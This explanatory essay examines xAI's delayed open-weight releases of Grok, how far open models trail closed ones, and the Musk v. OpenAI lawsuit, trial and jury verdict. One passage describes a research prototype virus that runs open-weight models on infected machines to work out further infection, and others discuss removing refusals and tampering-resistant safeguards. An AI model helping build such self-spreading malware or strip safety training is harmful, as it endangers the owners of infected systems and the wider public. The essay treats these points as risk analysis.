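Musk's policy of publishing each model after its successor is released is a crude safety measure, whatever his reasons for it. How well it works depends on how far open models trail closed ones. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, puts the gap at only a few months. If the gap is four months, a frontier developer that publishes a model after twelve months is releasing something eight months behind what people can already download. The faster capabilities grow,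 the weaker that model is compared with the open models already available, and the less marginal risk its release adds.

In absolute terms, the delay before release protects less, because year-old models are themselves becoming dangerous. In August 2025 xAI wrote that its models remained below a human professional at hacking. By June 2026 it wrote that frontier models, given the right tools, could provide "meaningful uplift" in cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues had based their low risk estimate for one kind of hacking tool partly on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders wouldn't change dramatically. After such a change, their 2024 estimate needs redoing, and xAI can't simply apply it to Grok 4 or later models.

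Researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and elsewhere have also built a prototype computer virus that runs open-weight models on the machines it infects and uses them to work out how to infect more, Clark reports in *Import AI 467*. Open weights are especially well suited to this kind of misuse, because a provider could stop a virus that relied on a closed model by cutting off its account. This was a laboratory demonstration, and Grok-2 would be a poor choice for such a virus, since few infected machines would have eight data-centre GPUs. But developers keep making smaller models more capable.

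Delay would matter less if safeguards could survive retraining, but the evidence that they can is mixed. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training material by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found that this did not substantially change the model's performance in biology. They also cite a 2025 paper in which O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering dangerous material out of the training data does produce safeguards that resist tampering. Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with Grok 3, which xAI has already trained.

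The larger weakness of relying on delay is that it depends on other companies' decisions. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already public, but after enough such releases, the public models may be capable of serious harm. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. When they wrote, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High risk in biology. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace.

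CFG instead proposes tying how openly a model is released to how safe it has been shown to be. xAI would then test each old model with its refusals removed before publishing it. Grok 3 would very likely pass if it were judged against the open models of December 2026. Grok 4 and its successors are less certain to pass, but a fixed waiting period treats all these models the same.

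## The releases and Musk's complaint that OpenAI is closed

Musk announced the Grok-1 release eleven days after he sued OpenAI, partly for no longer sharing its technology. People have since argued about the lawsuit and the Grok releases together, mixing three separate questions: whether OpenAI broke a promise, whether Musk meets his own standard, and whether it is safe to publish powerful models at all.

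### The lawsuit, the emails and the release

Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, co-chaired it until February 2018 and gave it, by his own count, more than $44 million. On 29 February 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in a California state court. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had agreed in 2015 to build a non-profit laboratory that would be open-source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations". He said OpenAI broke this "Founding Agreement" in March 2023, when it released GPT-4 without explaining how the model worked, and that it kept this secret mainly for commercial reasons.

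OpenAI answered on 5 March by publishing some of Musk's old emails. The one that drew most attention was from January 2016. In it, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first chief scientist, told Musk that as they got "closer to building AI, it will make sense to start being less open". Sutskever thought the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) concluded that Musk had never taken the mission to include open-sourcing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work.

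Six days later Musk promised to open Grok, and on 17 March xAI published the weights. When ChatGPT's account on X joked about the release, Musk replied, "Tell us more about the 'Open' part of OpenAI". The criticism was fair that day, since anyone could download xAI's current model and GPT-4's design was still secret. But when Musk sued, Grok's weights had been as closed as GPT-4's. The timing suggests that the lawsuit influenced the release, though he may have been planning to publish the weights anyway.

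### What OpenAI promised

The Founding Agreement is Musk's name for an understanding he pieces together from emails and corporate papers. The most formal of these is OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which the company later attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator. OpenAI also described its plans to the IRS in 2016, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

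| Date | Document | On openness | Musk's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman's email proposing the laboratory | "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't" | Replied "Agree on all" |
| December 2015 | Certificate of incorporation | OpenAI will "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" | Co-chair at the launch |
| January 2016 | Sutskever's email | Less openness as AI gets closer | Replied "Yup" |
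| March 2016 | Brockman's draft answers to *Wired* magazine | Give research away for now, but perhaps not a dangerous technology | Replied "Sounds good" |
| 2016 | Statement to the IRS | OpenAI will share its software "under open source software licenses" | – |
| August 2017 | California registration | OpenAI "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way" | Listed as a director |

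OpenAI expressed more support for openness in its official filings than its founders did in private. The certificate qualifies the commitment with "seek to" and "when applicable", but the statement to the IRS uses an unqualified "will".

Each side left out parts of the emails that hurt its case. In the complaint, Musk's lawyers recount Altman's June 2015 proposal and the reply "Agree on all" but omit the sentence about what should and shouldn't be open-sourced, though they did attach the email as an exhibit. OpenAI left out the end of Sutskever's sentence, where he wrote that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". This is awkward for OpenAI because Sutskever was its chief scientist, and that same year the charity told the IRS that sharing research was central to its mission. But it doesn't help Musk much, because he read the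 email at the time and agreed within five minutes.

The rest of the exchange makes "Yup" less damaging to Musk than OpenAI implied. Musk had forwarded to his colleagues a message he'd received warning that open-sourcing AI could make the world more dangerous. Sutskever's reply was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI very quickly improves itself far beyond human ability. He wrote that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Musk was therefore agreeing to less openness for the sake of safety, and his version of the Founding Agreement has an exception for safety. The email shows that he didn't expect OpenAI to publish everything forever, but not that he agreed to secrecy for business reasons.

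Musk's claim that OpenAI's secrecy was commercial looks at least half right. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 cited both the competitive landscape and safety as reasons for leaving out the details. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the court heard at the 2026 trial that OpenAI had removed the open-source language from its certificate in 2022, and that Altman's reason for not being open was to avoid speeding up competitors. A laboratory worried about a reckless race might well want slower rivals, but so would any business.

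OpenAI told the public and the authorities that it would be far more open than it turned out to be, and Musk has good grounds to complain about that. To win in court, he needed to show that he had given his money on the condition that OpenAI would be open, and the evidence for a binding promise to him is weaker.

### What the trial decided

Musk dropped the state lawsuit in June 2024 and sued again in federal court that August. The main claims that reached the jury were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust exists when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose, and whoever holds the property must use it for that purpose.

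In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company but called the existence of the trust a toss-up, Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. In January 2026 she found the evidence unclear but sent the case to trial. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quoted her summary of Musk's claim that he had attached "two fundamental terms" to his gifts: that OpenAI be open source and that it stay a non-profit.

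The trial opened in Oakland on 28 April. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury there was no record of any promise to Musk to "open-source everything". When Musk took the stand, Savitt confronted him with the "Yup" email and then asked whether xAI had made its own advanced versions of Grok open source. "No, but it will," Musk said, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. He gave no date, and his own deadline for open-sourcing Grok 3 had passed two months earlier.

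Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued in closing that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves while failing to open-source OpenAI's technology as its charter required. Sarah Eddy replied for OpenAI that no testimony or document showed any restriction on Musk's donations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Musk's former chief of staff, Sam Teller, had testified that he hadn't heard of any conditions. Eddy also argued that if Musk really believed AGI had to come from a non-profit, open-source company, he would have started one, but he launched xAI "as a for-profit."

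On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The legal deadlines were two or three years, depending on the claim. The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the case, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk's earlier complaints can't have helped his case on timing. In September 2020, when OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, he wrote on Twitter that this seemed "the opposite of open".

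Some accounts overstate the verdict. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reports that jurors answered only two of the form's eight questions, yet it describes the verdict as finding that OpenAI "did not breach" the charitable trust. Both questions concerned the deadline, and the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had promised to be open or whether keeping GPT-4 secret broke that promise.

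Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). He was asking for up to $134 billion for OpenAI's non-profit arm, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of the for-profit conversion. Even if he had won all of this, OpenAI could have kept its weights private.

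### The charge of hypocrisy

Musk can answer Eddy's question. OpenAI accepted his donations as a charity publicly committed to openness. xAI made no such commitment when it began, and its money came from investors who expected a return. Someone who gives money to a free clinic can object when it becomes a private hospital, even if he owns a private hospital. xAI has also published Grok-1 and Grok-2, though it had no obligation to do so.

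That is a good answer about the promise, but Musk has also made a broader argument about what kind of company should build AGI, regardless of what anyone promised. In the complaint he wrote that AGI in the hands of "a closed, for-profit company like Google" was an especially serious danger to humanity, and that he still believed this. xAI is a for-profit company and its best models are closed, so by his reasoning it is dangerous too. Publishing Grok-1 and Grok-2 doesn't change that, because the danger he described comes from whoever controls the most powerful system.

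The complaint also contains a standard for openness that xAI doesn't meet. Musk credited OpenAI for publishing a detailed paper on GPT-3's design and training data, though it never released the model's weights. He attacked GPT-4 because it was released with no scientific publications, "just press releases bragging about performance". xAI did the reverse of what OpenAI had done with GPT-3, releasing Grok-2's weights with no paper and no account of the data. Weights are more useful to most people than a paper, but a laboratory that wants to build something similar would learn more from the paper.

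xAI guards its current technology much as OpenAI does. It sued OpenAI over trade secrets, alleging that its rival had induced an engineer, Xuechen Li, to steal them. A judge dismissed that case in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show any such inducement, South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. There is nothing unusual about a company protecting its secrets. But Musk had accused OpenAI of keeping technology "closed and secret for proprietary commercial reasons", and it's hard to think of a better description of a trade secret.

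### xAI's use of OpenAI's models

Savitt got another useful admission from Musk on 30 April, when he asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train its own. Musk said that AI companies generally do this. When Savitt took that as a yes, Musk answered "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*. The exchange doesn't establish which versions of Grok were trained this way, or to what extent.

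xAI has, at least partly, done to OpenAI what the Grok-2 licence forbids anyone to do to xAI. Musk is probably right that the practice is common, and OpenAI's own terms forbid customers to build competing models from its outputs. But xAI didn't have to include a ban, and Grok-1's licence had none. This is one of the few points on which Musk's practice contradicts itself, regardless of what OpenAI promised him.

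### Fear of AI and reasons for openness

Musk has warned for more than a decade that AI could destroy humanity, but he has also always feared the wrong people controlling it, and giving models away is easier to reconcile with that second fear. In 2014 he tried to stop Google from buying the AI company DeepMind, telling its co-founder that Google's Larry Page should not control the future of AI. In an April 2016 email he called AI a double-edged sword and wrote that he and his colleagues had created OpenAI so that its power would be "not controlled by any one company or person".

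Publishing weights eases fears about control but worsens fears about misuse. In 2016 Musk seemed to accept the compromise of sharing freely while AI was weak and sharing less as it became dangerous. Sutskever and Brockman each put a version of this to him, and he agreed with both.

His policy for Grok differs from the 2016 compromise, under which OpenAI would at some point stop publishing. xAI would publish every model, however capable, once its successor is established, and "No, but it will" amounts to the same promise. The policy does keep the newest model private and give everyone else some time to prepare, but release depends on whether the next product is ready, not on what the old one can do. xAI's June 2026 safety framework would let the company refuse to publish a model, because it makes release depend on acceptable risk, but Musk attached no such condition when he promised to publish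 Grok 3.

The delay also weakens Musk's argument that openness is a check on power, because companies with the most powerful systems give up very little control by releasing models they have already replaced.

His testimony is harder to reconcile with either policy. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, he told the jury that AI might end up "killing us all" unless people who wanted to profit from it were kept away, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. Yet Grok-1's licence lets anyone sell the model. Savitt also brought up a 2023 letter calling for a pause in developing giant AI models, which Musk had signed shortly before incorporating xAI. Musk called it "just an open, non-binding letter".

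Savitt suggested that Musk worries about safety mostly when somebody else is in charge. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, partly supported this. He recalled Musk telling staff in 2018 that he was leaving to build AGI, and that he wanted to build it fast because he feared someone else would get there first and do the wrong thing. That fear can be sincere, but it leads Musk to trust his own company with what he thinks is too dangerous for others. Altman testified that he had much the same worry about Musk.

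Musk's complaint cites a delayed release that fits his warnings better than his own policy does. He praised OpenAI for publishing the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, even though people could fine-tune it for misuse. OpenAI had held that version back for about nine months while it released smaller ones and studied how people might abuse them. It then published the findings, with outside researchers among the authors. xAI published no such study when it released Grok-2.
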